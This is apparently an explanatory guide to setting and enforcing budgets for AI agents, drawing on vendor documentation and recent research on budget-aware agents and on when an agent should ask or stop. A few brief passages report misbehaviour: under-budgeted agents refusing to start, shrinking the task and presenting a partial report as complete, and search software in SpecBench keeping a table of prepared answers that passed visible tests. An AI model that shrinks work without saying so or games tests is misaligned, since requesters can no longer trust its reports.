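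Spending can far exceed a planned budget if nobody enforces it. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* reports on an Amazon project that used Claude to match author records with product listings. The project ran 860% over budget, which implies a plan of about $190,000. Nobody noticed the overrun for five months, and the project failed. Amazon described such cases as isolated.

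A payment setting can also be mistaken for a spending limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, paid for coding sessions from an account that charged a card another $1,000 whenever its balance ran out. This setting fixed the size of each payment but did not limit the total.

Anthropic offers separate features for advisory budgets, covered in its *Task budgets*, and enforced budgets, covered in its *Session budgets*.

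| | Task budget | Session budget |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Advisory | Enforced |
| Unit | Tokens, with a minimum of 20,000 | US dollars, at public list prices |
| What it covers | Everything the agent does in response to one user message | The whole session, including any helper agents |
| At the limit | The agent should wrap up, but may overrun | The platform pauses the session before the next model request |
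| Where it works | Direct calls to Anthropic's models | Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents |

When a task has a budget, Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown of tokens into the conversation, and the agent uses it to set priorities and finish in an orderly way. The agent may exceed the budget if interrupting an action would do more harm than completing it. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets*, only the model receives the countdown, so a requester who wants to track usage has to add up the tokens separately.

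Task budgets are still in beta. In late 2026, the supported models included Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but not Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.6. The feature doesn't work in Claude Code, Anthropic's Cowork app or Managed Agents. Session budgets exist only in Managed Agents, so a requester can't use both features on the same run and has to make up for whichever one is missing.

In Managed Agents, the requester can write the budget into the task specification. A small program can also read the session's running total and send the agent a message when the total reaches, say, 80% of the cap.

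For direct calls, Anthropic suggests combining a task budget with max_tokens, a setting that cuts off a response at a fixed length. But max_tokens applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes 25 requests with max_tokens at 64,000 could write 1.6 million tokens. The harness therefore also has to limit the number of requests or the total cost.

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* gives an example that caps a session at 25 iterations and $5. LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to models, adds up the cost and refuses further requests once the session is over budget. Its counters expire after an hour by default, so anyone running a longer job should change that setting, or the count may restart from zero.

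### How a task budget counts tokens

A model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness usually resends the whole conversation each time, but a task budget counts each piece of text only once. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks a software project for security problems in three requests.

| Request | Tokens that count against the budget | Tokens the harness sends | Budget left |
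|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 of reasoning and a tool call | About 20 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6,800: a 2,800-token tool result, then 4,000 of reasoning and another tool call | About 7,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 7,200: a 1,200-token tool result and a 6,000-token report | About 13,000 | 81,000 |

The run uses 19,000 tokens of its budget, although the harness sends about 20,800 and the agent writes another 15,000. For example, the harness resends the 5,000 tokens from the first request twice as history, but they count only once toward the budget.

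Resent text makes little difference over three requests, but it can account for most of the bill on a long run. Suppose an agent makes 60 requests, and each adds 2,000 tokens of the agent's own output and 1,000 tokens of tool results. The task budget counts about 180,000 tokens. Ignoring the original message, the harness sends

3,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 59) = 5.31 million tokens

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists prices of $4 per million tokens sent to the model and $20 per million tokens the model writes. At those prices, the run would cost about $23.60, of which about $21.20 would pay for text sent to the model. Caching, which stores text the model has already processed, lowers the price of resending that text to $0.20 per million tokens. This would reduce the cost of the run to about $4.30, including the storage charge.

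The same token budget can lead to very different bills, so it can't replace a limit on money. Changing the budget figure with every request can prevent the cache from working. Anthropic recommends setting the figure once and letting the server count the tokens.

### Carrying the count forward

A new message from the user starts a fresh task budget, although for now the countdown still includes earlier history that remains in the context. If one of the restart loops described earlier starts 20 new sessions with a budget of 100,000 tokens each, the whole job can therefore use 2 million tokens.

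Compaction can also reset the count. When Anthropic's servers compact the conversation, they carry the count forward. When the harness writes its own summary, the server has no record of what the deleted messages used, so the countdown starts again from the full total. The harness has to send the correct figure in a setting called remaining:

remaining = total budget − tokens used in the messages removed so far

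If the budget is 128,000 tokens and the removed messages used 45,000, the harness sends 83,000 as the remaining budget. If a later compaction removes messages that used another 50,000, it sends 33,000. Without this setting, a harness that compacted its history every 45,000 tokens would keep giving the agent a nearly full budget, and the agent would never have a reason to wrap up.

The server already counts the new summary and every message still in the conversation. If the harness makes the opposite mistake and subtracts those tokens too, the countdown includes them twice and the agent stops too soon. The harness should change the figure only when it removes messages, and send the same figure with every request until the next compaction.

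### A cap that pauses the run

A session budget counts model tokens, web searches at $10 per thousand and running time at $0.08 an hour. It uses list prices, so a company with a discount reaches the cap before its actual bill does. The platform compares the total with the cap before each model request and lets any request already in progress finish, so the final cost can slightly exceed the cap.

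Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, tested this with an agent that had to write a brief on companies that sell software-monitoring tools. Avilla instructed the agent to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete, and set a deliberately low cap of 10 cents. The session paused at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and about 14 seconds of running time, before the agent had written any messages. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent continued from where it stopped and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83.

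A paused session keeps its files and history. It accepts only what is needed to settle work already in progress, such as the result of a tool call, and rejects new requests, so the requester has to raise or remove the cap before asking for a progress report. Anthropic doesn't let anyone add a cap to an existing session or restore one after removing it, so the requester also has to decide on a cap before starting.

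For an agent that runs on a schedule, the cap applies to each run. A daily job with a $20 cap can spend $600 in 30 days, so the company needs a monthly limit too. Pausing the agent also does not switch off anything it has rented. If the agent in the AWS case had paused after ordering its servers, AWS would have kept charging for them.

In systems without a shared cap, helper agents can push a task over its budget. AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* advises that a parent agent pass its remaining budget and time to any agents it starts. If an agent with a $20 limit starts five helpers and each gets its own $20 limit, the total can reach $120. If the parent has already spent $5, it should keep part of the remaining $15 for combining the helpers' work and divide the rest among them.

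### Choosing the size

Anthropic recommends measuring typical use before setting a task budget:

1. Run a representative set of tasks without a task budget.
2. For each run, add up the tokens the agent wrote and the tokens in its tool results.
3. Start near the 99th percentile of those totals.
4. Test higher and lower budgets and compare the results.

A generous enforced limit is still wise during the trials, because an agent can get stuck in a loop then too.

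Suppose a requester tests the quarterly report task 20 times on copies of old ledgers. These invented figures show how many thousands of tokens each run used, from lowest to highest: 58, 61, 64, 66, 69, 70, 72, 75, 77, 79, 82, 84, 88, 91, 95, 101, 108, 117, 132 and 190.

| Possible budget | Tokens | Runs that needed more |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 80,500 | 10 of 20 |
| Average | About 89,000 | 7 of 20 |
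| 95th percentile | 132,000 | 1 of 20 |
| Largest run | 190,000 | None |

A limit set at the average would have been too small for about a third of the runs. With 20 runs, the best available estimate of the 99th percentile is the largest value, 190,000, and that is probably too low. The chance that the largest of n runs reaches the true 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 18% for 20 runs and 63% for 100. The requester might therefore start at 220,000 or 250,000.

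The requester should also find out why one run used 190,000 tokens. If that quarter's ledger had an unusual number of corrections, the run belongs in the sample. If the agent repeated a broken database query 40 times, the requester should fix the query and leave the run out. Runs that produced a poor report should stay out too, because they don't show how many tokens a good one needs.

The other limits can come from the same trials. If the most expensive run cost $12 and the slowest took 70 minutes, the original specification's limits of $20 and two hours leave a reasonable margin.

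Running 20 trials isn't practical for someone who needs to run a job only once. They can instead start with a low session cap, look at the work when the session pauses, and raise the cap if the agent is making progress. This preserves the work already done, but someone has to be available to respond, and a session that pauses at 2 a.m. may sit idle until morning. Anthropic can notify a supervising program when a session reaches its cap, but if that program always raises the cap, the result is the same as Jenkins's automatic payments.

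An advisory budget that is too low does more harm because it changes the work. Anthropic warns that an agent with 20,000 tokens for a coding job that takes several hours may refuse to start, shrink the task drastically or stop early with a partial result. Someone who didn't know about the budget might blame the instructions or the model. Anthropic advises raising the budget before investigating anything else. Of these problems, a shrunken task is the hardest to notice. An agent short of tokens might analyse only the three largest sales regions and present the result as the quarterly report, so the check should confirm that the report covers every region.

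AWS recommends monitoring how often runs reach their limits. If they often do, it suggests narrowing the task or dividing it among smaller agents. It also suggests loosening specifications whose limits no run ever reaches. That makes sense for checkpoints that delay the work without leading to any decisions, but less sense for a spending cap, which doesn't affect runs that stay below it and is there for the rare run that goes wrong.

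### What to require at the limit

OpenAI's rule for Goals in Codex is that when the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and name the next useful step. The Goal's status is then "budget-limited", which is separate from "complete". In one of Anthropic's products for workplace teams, Claude stops at the monthly spending limit and tells the requester that it couldn't finish.

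A specification should tell the agent that, when the budget runs low, it should stop starting new work, save what it has, and report what is done, what is not done and what it could do with more money or time. The requester needs this report to decide whether to pay for the rest. These steps use part of the budget, so the agent has to begin them before it runs out. For the quarterly report, the requester could write: "When you have used $17 of the $20, or 100 minutes of the two hours, do not start another region. Save your work and write the handover report." The agent also needs a way to track its spending, such as messages from the harness.

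| Part of the handover report | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | Stopped near the budget limit; the report is not complete |
| Done | Five of seven regions; their totals match the ledger |
| Not done | The northern and western regions, the company total and the commentary |
| Saved work | Tables and calculations in the project folder; no programs still running |
| What more would buy | About $6.40 for the two regions, at the $3.20 each that the others cost; the commentary would cost extra |

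The estimate in the last row is based on the recorded cost of finished regions, so the requester can check it. It could still be wrong if the remaining regions are harder. The agent should also save its work after each region, because a sudden jump in cost could push it past both the $17 mark and the cap in a single request. In that case, the saved files and the log have to replace the handover report.

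The success criteria stay the same when the money runs out. A correct report on five of the seven regions may be useful to the finance team, but the board needs all seven. Any software that receives the result should therefore check why the run stopped before passing the work on. In Anthropic's system, one agent in a group can finish its part normally while the whole session stops at its budget, so the software should check the session's status, not just the agent's. Otherwise, it could send the board a report with two regions missing.

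## How agents behave under a stated budget, and how far to let them explore

The handover rule for the quarterly report depends on the agent noticing when it has used $17 of its $20 and changing course, which it can't do without information about its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a set of hard web research questions, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question when its limit was 30, and 14.2 when its limit was 100. The agent didn't know how many searches remained, and tended to stop when it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck.

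### Showing the agent what it has left

Liu and colleagues built Budget Tracker, which adds a short status message after every tool result. For web research, the message shows how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many it has left. The initial instructions also explain how to behave as the budget shrinks.

| Share of budget left | Searches at a time | Pages to open | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
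| 70% or more | 3–5, on varied lines | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2 or 3, more precise | 1 or 2 | Settle the open questions |
| 10–30% | 1 | At most 1 | Check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 if essential | 1 if essential | Answer, or admit that there is no answer |

The researchers then compared agents with and without the tracker under the same limits.

| Task and model | Limit | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
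|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 searches and 100 pages | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 tool calls | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 tool calls | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 tool calls | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 tool calls | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The tracker helped most where the limit was tight. On software repairs with a limit of 50 calls, agents without it used 46 on average, so many probably ran out before finishing. Agents without the tracker scored 53.2% when the limit was raised to 60, so the tracker helped slightly more than ten extra calls did. On web research, where agents rarely reached the limit, the tracker added 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions, and some of those gains are small enough to be chance.

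Budget Tracker supplies both a running balance and rules for using it, and the experiments do not separate their effects. A requester should therefore provide both. For the quarterly report, the rules could be: "With more than half the budget left, look into every unexplained change in regional sales above 5%. With less than half, look into only the largest. With 15% left, stop and write the handover report."

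The harness can report budget use automatically or give the agent a command that prints it, for example as "$11.40 of $20 spent, 63 of 120 minutes used". A command keeps the transcript shorter, but the agent has to think to run it, and an agent that underestimates the remaining work has little reason to.

### Forecasting the cost of the remaining work

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can estimate how much more of its budget a task will need. Five models did four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs, and a simulation of running a warehouse. The researchers recorded each run. They then showed the same model the record up to each step, with its usage so far, and asked how much more the task would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound, or declare that it could no longer finish within the budget. Answering did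 not use up the task's budget, because the questions came after the run.

When a run had succeeded, a range that contained the true remaining cost scored

1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / true remaining cost

with a minimum of zero. Every other prediction scored zero. Suppose that the agent really needed another 40,000 tokens.

| Prediction | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 38,000–42,000 | 0.9 | Correct and narrow |
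| 30,000–50,000 | 0.5 | Correct, but half as wide as the cost itself |
| 10,000–60,000 | 0 | Correct, but too wide to be useful |
| 20,000–35,000 | 0 | Too low |
| "Impossible" | 0 | The agent did finish |

For failed runs, the score combined the share of "impossible" verdicts that were right (precision) with the share of hopeless moments that received one (recall):

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

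If a model gives the verdict ten times and is right eight times, its precision is 0.8. But if there were 40 hopeless moments, its recall is only 0.2, and its score is 0.32. A model that gives accurate warnings too late therefore scores badly.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, cost predictions were too low more often than too high. On software repairs, the predicted range contained the true cost between 6.5% of the time (Qwen3 235B, the worst of the five models) and 44% of the time (GPT-5.2 Instant, the best). Warnings of failure also came late. On runs that failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth. With a budget of $20, a typical warning would arrive after the agent had spent $16.

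Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at forecasting what those tasks would cost. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate (75.8%), but its forecast ranges contained the true cost only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lin and colleagues report a weak correlation of about 0.35 between task success and forecasting skill, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure is only a rough guide, because the paper attaches it to different pairs of measures in different places. In its published results for the three tasks that have a success rate, the correlation between success and accurate ranges works out at 0.44, but it drops to about −0.06 without Qwen3 235B, which was generally weak at both. All five models are now out of date, but there is little reason to assume that a newer model forecasts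 well just because it succeeds at its tasks.

Training closed part of the gap. On the box puzzles, after a small model was trained on worked examples, its accuracy in judging whether it could still finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, the ranges it predicted for the cost contained the true value only 47% of the time. Little of the improvement carried over to other tasks.

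Simple arithmetic can give an earlier warning when a job consists of similar parts. Lin and colleagues compared the agents' warehouse forecasts with a calculation that assumed every remaining step would use the average amount so far. The agents usually predicted storage space better, but the calculation was often as good for money. Suppose the first two regions in the quarterly report cost $3.20 each. At that rate, the remaining five would need $16, but the agent has only $13.60 left. A script can warn of this shortfall when the agent has spent a third of the budget, which leaves time to narrow the report or find more money. The script would miss an unusually difficult region, so the agent should also name any remaining part it expects to differ from the rest.

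### When to stop a run that looks hopeless

Lin and colleagues calculated that automatically stopping each run at the first "impossible" verdict would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The results also varied greatly by task.

| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per model |
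|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 0–19% | 0 or 1 |
| Box puzzles | 11–48% | 0–7 |
| Software repairs | 7–51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 50–189 |

The research runs were usually too short for a warning to save much. The results were most encouraging on software repairs, although each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs there. On the warehouse task, GPT-5.2 would have saved 91% of the tokens on failed runs, but it raised 176 false alarms. Each run offered only ten chances to raise an alarm, so the false alarms must have come from at least 18 of the 64 runs that could have succeeded. Stopping at the first alarm would therefore have ended more than a quarter of those runs.

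Suppose 30 of 100 tasks fail and each failure uses 200,000 tokens, for a total of 6 million. Automatic early stopping would save between 1.68 million (28%) and 3.84 million (64%) of those tokens, but would lose between 1.6 and 4.2 successes. If the smallest saving goes with the smallest loss, it saves roughly a million tokens for each success lost. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, that is about $20, or less if most of the tokens are input. Automatic stopping is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than that.

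A requester could also use the saved tokens for new attempts. If an attempt takes 200,000 tokens, 3.84 million tokens are enough for about 19 attempts, and four or five successes would make up for the 4.2 lost. At the lower end, 1.68 million tokens are enough for about eight attempts, which would have to make up for 1.6 lost successes. In both cases, about one new attempt in five must succeed to keep the total the same. That success rate is plausible if failures are largely a matter of luck, but unlikely if the agent lacks the ability or information to do the task.

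Automatic stopping therefore suits large batches of long jobs that are each worth little, such as trying to reproduce thousands of old fault reports. For a job like the quarterly report, the run should pause on an "impossible" verdict and the agent should send the requester its reasons. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of someone's attention, and no work is lost.

### Dividing a budget among several lines of search

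An agent can also waste a budget by following one poor idea to the end, or by following too many. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, used a program to manage this choice. It treats research as a tree in which each branch is a line of inquiry. After every step, the model scores how much the step added. The program then picks the next branch at random, with each branch's chance in proportion to

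value^(1 / share of budget left)

Suppose one branch has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4. With the whole budget left, the exponent is 1 and the better branch has a 67% chance of being next. With half left, the values are squared and its chance rises to 80%. With a fifth left, it is 97%. The agent therefore explores early and concentrates on its best lead as the budget runs out. If it uses all its tool calls without reaching an answer, the program returns to the most promising unfinished branch and prompts the agent to answer from the evidence there.

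On four sets of questions that each require several lookups, this method answered 33.8% exactly with five tool calls, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Repeated independent attempts, with a vote on the answers, reached 33.4% with 20 calls. A test with ten calls shows which parts mattered:

| Method | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts with a vote | 26.8% |
| Tree, next branch chosen at random | 21.5% |
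| Tree, branches scored | 30.9% |
| Tree, branches scored and budget taken into account | 38.8% |

Branching without a good way to choose among branches made the results worse, because it spread the calls over dead ends. A larger budget didn't always help either. With Qwen3-30B, quadrupling the budget raised the success rate of independent attempts only from 28.9% to 29.3%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model repeating the same failed approach.

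Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, used a controller that estimates the value per unit of budget of searching, splitting the question into parts, or answering. With limits of two tool calls and 300 tokens, it answered 39% of one set of questions exactly, compared with 34% for a tree search based on Li and colleagues' method. Without the part that responds to the remaining budget, the figure fell to 35%. On another set, raising the limits to three calls and 500 tokens lowered a score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.56, perhaps because the extra search was redundant or brought in misleading material. The controller's results were mixed on the largest Qwen model tested. The budgets were also tiny, so these results are weak evidence about jobs that last for hours.

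Liu and colleagues extended Budget Tracker into a fuller system, BATS, which also plans the search and checks each proposed answer. On the hard research questions, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 12.6% to 24.6% under the same limit of 100 searches and 100 pages. But BATS used much more of that limit, making about 87 searches per question instead of 14, and cost about $1.10 per question instead of 10 cents. At similar cost, BATS still beat making repeated attempts and taking a vote. A fair choice between two methods that "use the same budget" therefore requires knowing what each one actually spent.

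### Training agents to keep to a budget

Showing an agent its remaining budget may not be enough to keep it within that budget, particularly if the model is small. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3.5 on everyday tasks in simulated apps. The models could see their total and remaining budget at every step. With a limit of 36 steps, the larger model finished within budget on 37% of tasks and the smaller one on 19%.

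The researchers then trained the models with budgets that varied from task to task and compared ways of rewarding them. One of the simplest, which rewarded only finishing successfully within the budget, scored an average of 3.3 points below the best method at each budget. The most consistent method, which adjusted its penalties during training, averaged 2.9 points below the best. A fixed penalty for every overrun generally produced the agents that stayed within budget most often, but they averaged 6.0 points below the best, perhaps because they became too hesitant near the limit. Cutting off every training run at the limit led to an average gap of 7.6 points, possibly because the agents never learned from what happened afterwards.

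The trained agents coped with budgets they had not seen in training and with a different set of assistant tasks. On those tasks, success rose as tight budgets were loosened, then levelled off. No method made agents obey every budget, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs an enforced cutoff. They trained only small models, usually once per method, so the methods could rank differently in other settings.

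The agents also adapted to the unit of the budget. With a limit of ten steps, three of the trained versions averaged about 1.9 requests to the apps per step, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 with a limit of 32. The instructions had encouraged grouping requests this way, which is a sensible way to save steps but doesn't reduce the number of requests. If each request costs money, a limit on steps may barely change the bill, so the requester should limit what they pay for.

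### Setting limits on exploration

Most requesters can't train a model or build a search program, but they can write down how far the agent should explore. In the earlier checkout service example, the agent has to reduce p95 latency from 180 ms to below 120 ms with all the correctness tests passing. Nobody knows in advance which change will work.

| Decision | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Approaches to try | At most four, each changing a different part of the service; describe each one in the log before starting it |
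| Time without progress | Leave an approach after three attempts in a row that fail to lower the best p95 by at least 5 ms, or after 30 minutes |
| Areas to leave alone | Other services, the public interface and the choice of database |
| Best result so far | Save a version whenever p95 reaches a new low and all the tests pass; restore the best saved version before finishing |
| Reserve | Keep 15% of the budget for the final checks and the report |

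The number of approaches depends on how likely each one is to work. If each has an independent chance q of success, the chance that at least one of n approaches succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each approach has a 30% chance of success (q), the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two approaches, 76% with four and 94% with eight. Going from four to eight adds 18 points but halves the money available for each approach, which may lower q. The formula also fails if the approaches are really the same idea, as with the Qwen model that gained almost nothing from four times the budget. Requiring each approach to change a different part of the service guards against this, and the requester can check the log to see whether they did.

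The threshold for progress has to be larger than the normal variation in the measurement. If the same code gives results up to 4 ms apart, a 2 ms gain could be noise, and an agent that counts it as progress may stay with a failing approach for hours. Some work also makes results worse before it improves them. An agent that reorganises the code may see no improvement until the last step, so the specification could allow one such attempt if the agent states beforehand how much of the budget it will need and what gain it expects.

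BATS has more flexible rules for changing direction. After checking a proposed answer, the agent continues on the same path if the fault looks fixable and enough budget remains. It changes course if the plan has a basic flaw, if repeated searches have failed, or if too little budget remains to finish that path. Before doing either, it writes a summary of what failed, why, and which findings are still useful. It also keeps abandoned steps in its plan so that it doesn't repeat them. In a version that stopped at the first answer it accepted, removing the answer check lowered success on the research questions from 18.7% to 15.4%.

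Letting the agent keep looking after it had accepted an answer raised success from 18.7% to 24.6%. This makes sense when nobody can test the answer directly, because a second attempt may expose a mistake in the first. The checkout task is clearly complete when two conditions are met, so the agent should stop there. Otherwise it may use the rest of the budget on extra speed that nobody asked for.

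Excluding some areas from the search saves money and can also protect the result. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects, with and without a web search. For gpt-oss-120b, searching improved 44% of the answers that had been weak or middling without it, but worsened 32% of those that were already good. The model scored 0.72 when it decided for itself whether to search and 0.76 when it searched every time. It would have scored 0.81 if it had chosen perfectly for each question. Models are therefore poor judges of when to search, but a blanket ban on searching would also do harm. The requester can instead exclude questions that are already settled. In the quarterly report, the precedence table fixes the definition of revenue, so the agent has no reason to search old emails for another one.

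The rule about saving the best result matters because the last attempt is often not the best. Suppose the agent's first approach lowers p95 to 135 ms and then stalls. Its second approach reaches 126 ms, and a further change reaches 112 ms but breaks a correctness test. If the budget runs out there, the agent should restore the 126 ms version and report that it missed the target. Without a saved version, it would have to hand over broken code or exceed its budget to undo the change.

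The best version also has to be chosen by a measure the requester trusts. In SpecBench, the search software discarded a real compiler because a table of prepared answers passed more of the visible tests. For long explorations, it is safer to keep the two or three best versions and compare them at the end with checks the agent has not seen.

### Limits that depend on the clock

A rule such as "leave an approach after 30 minutes" works only if the agent knows how much time has passed. A model receives text, and the output of a 40-minute test can look exactly like the output of a ten-second one. The agent can guess from the kind of work it has done, but the guess may be badly wrong if a program hung or a server was slow. The budget experiments above don't show how accurate these guesses are, because they limited tokens, tool calls, steps and simulated weeks, and the harness or the task instructions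 supplied the running totals.

An agent can easily keep track of time if the harness adds the current time and the duration of each command to every tool result, or if the agent runs a command that prints the time. The specification should give the deadline as a clock time with a time zone, such as "noon on Friday, London time". A limit such as "two hours" is harder to follow after a restart because the new session may have no record of when the first one began, so the agent should log the start time in its first session.

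The agent also needs to know how long a step takes before starting it, as with the slow test suite in Khatri's study. If the checkout benchmark takes 12 minutes, an agent with 30 minutes left can run it twice, and it should save one run for the version it intends to hand over.

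## When the agent should ask, assume or stop

The requester's attention is limited too, and every question uses some of it. When the specification leaves something open, the agent can ask, assume something and carry on, or stop and report that it can't continue. The best choice depends mainly on how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

### Comparing a wrong guess with an interruption

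An agent should ask when

chance that its guess is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of asking

When the agent asks a question, someone spends time answering it and getting back to their own work, and the job may take longer. Suppose this costs $15 for each question about the quarterly report. This figure and those below are invented.

| Open point | Chance of a wrong guess | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Better choice |
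|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial or calendar quarters | 30% | $600 to redo the report | $180 | Ask |
| Order of the regions in a table | 50% | $2 to sort it again | $1 | Assume |
| Whether a folder called "old" is safe to delete | 4% | $5,000 if it holds the only copy of some invoices | $200 | Ask |

The agent should choose the order of the regions itself, even though it is least sure about that, because anyone can re-sort a table. It should ask about the folder despite being 96% sure, since the deletion is permanent. Under a rule such as "ask when you are less than 90% sure", it would ask about the order and delete the folder without asking.

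A guess can also become harder to reverse. Once the company has printed the report for the board, changing the order of the regions might cost $300, which raises the expected loss to $150. The assumption is cheap only if someone reviews it before printing.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule. A question's value is how much better the agent expects the result to be if it makes its best choice after hearing the answer instead of now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts when no question is worth asking. A question is worthless if every answer would lead to the same action, or if the requester can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained models to consider whether the answer mattered and whether users could give it.

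Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, in tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping. An adapted version did worse when Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight models in customer service for *Ask Less, Ask Better*. Agents using it earned slightly less reward than agents allowed to ask freely (47.4 points against 49.4) and used slightly more of the users' attention.

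Such a method depends on the agent's estimates, and the requester usually knows better how serious a mistake would be. The requester can include this in the specification: "A wrong definition of revenue would mean redoing the report, but the layout is easy to change."

### When an answer arrives too late

An answer loses value as the agent does more work that depends on it. The model of commitment by Gulati and colleagues puts a limit on what remains:

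VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is how much the information improves the result if it arrives at step t instead of never, and C(t) is again the share of the work so far that depends on that information.

To measure the effect of timing, they ran agents 6,048 times on 84 of the incomplete requests that Pu and colleagues had built. They first counted how many actions each agent needed with the complete request. In other runs, they supplied the missing fact after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." In some runs, they never supplied it. The agents couldn't ask questions, so their skill at asking did not affect the results.

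The table gives the average pass@3 for five of the groups. A case is one model working on one request.

| When the agent learned the missing detail | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
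| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Number of cases | 18 | 28 | 21 | 31 | 24 |

On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal from the start raised success from 0.40 to 0.80. Learning it 30% of the way through the task raised success by only 0.10, and learning it at 70% made no difference. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, which meant CSV. Agents that learned this early produced a CSV straight away. When they learned it halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and when they learned it at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

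Input details kept some value until about halfway through the run, perhaps because agents can find part of the information by exploring. On MCP-Atlas, though, little of that value was left by then. Gulati and colleagues write that most of the benefit can be recovered in the first half of the run, but their figures show a gain of 0.13 out of a possible 0.24 at 10% of the run, and only 0.03 at 30% and 50%.

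The paper's abstract also claims that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never receiving it, but the results contradict this. The three benchmarks provide 22 comparisons between learning a fact at 70% or 90% and never learning it. Learning it late raised the score in 12, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in six. On SWE-Bench Pro, late details of every kind helped, including constraints that arrived at 90% (0.68, against 0.56 without them). Some groups were small, so the drop from 0.33 to 0.25 for MCP-Atlas inputs at 90% amounts to about two of 28 cases.

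A requester who remembers a missing constraint late in the run should therefore still send it, though the agent may need to rebuild the affected work instead of patching it. In one of the paper's examples, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, and they sometimes introduced rounding errors when converting what they had already written.

The evidence for settling the goal immediately comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, where tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through usually meant after the first action. Nobody has tested whether 10% of a two-day run, which is nearly five hours, would be early enough. The amount of work that depends on the answer is a better guide to when to ask than elapsed time.

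### How often agents ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which agents could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, first doing so halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The agents had some prompting, since the instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to ask for it.

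GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. However, the models differ in many other ways, and the tasks were so hard that even complete requests produced few successes.

Agents do stop to ask in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. A sample of 500,000 turns, which Claude itself classified, gives the most common reasons for stopping:

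| Reason | Share of stops | How a requester could prevent some of them |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Say which matters more, such as speed or simplicity |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Give the agent access to the logs and tests |
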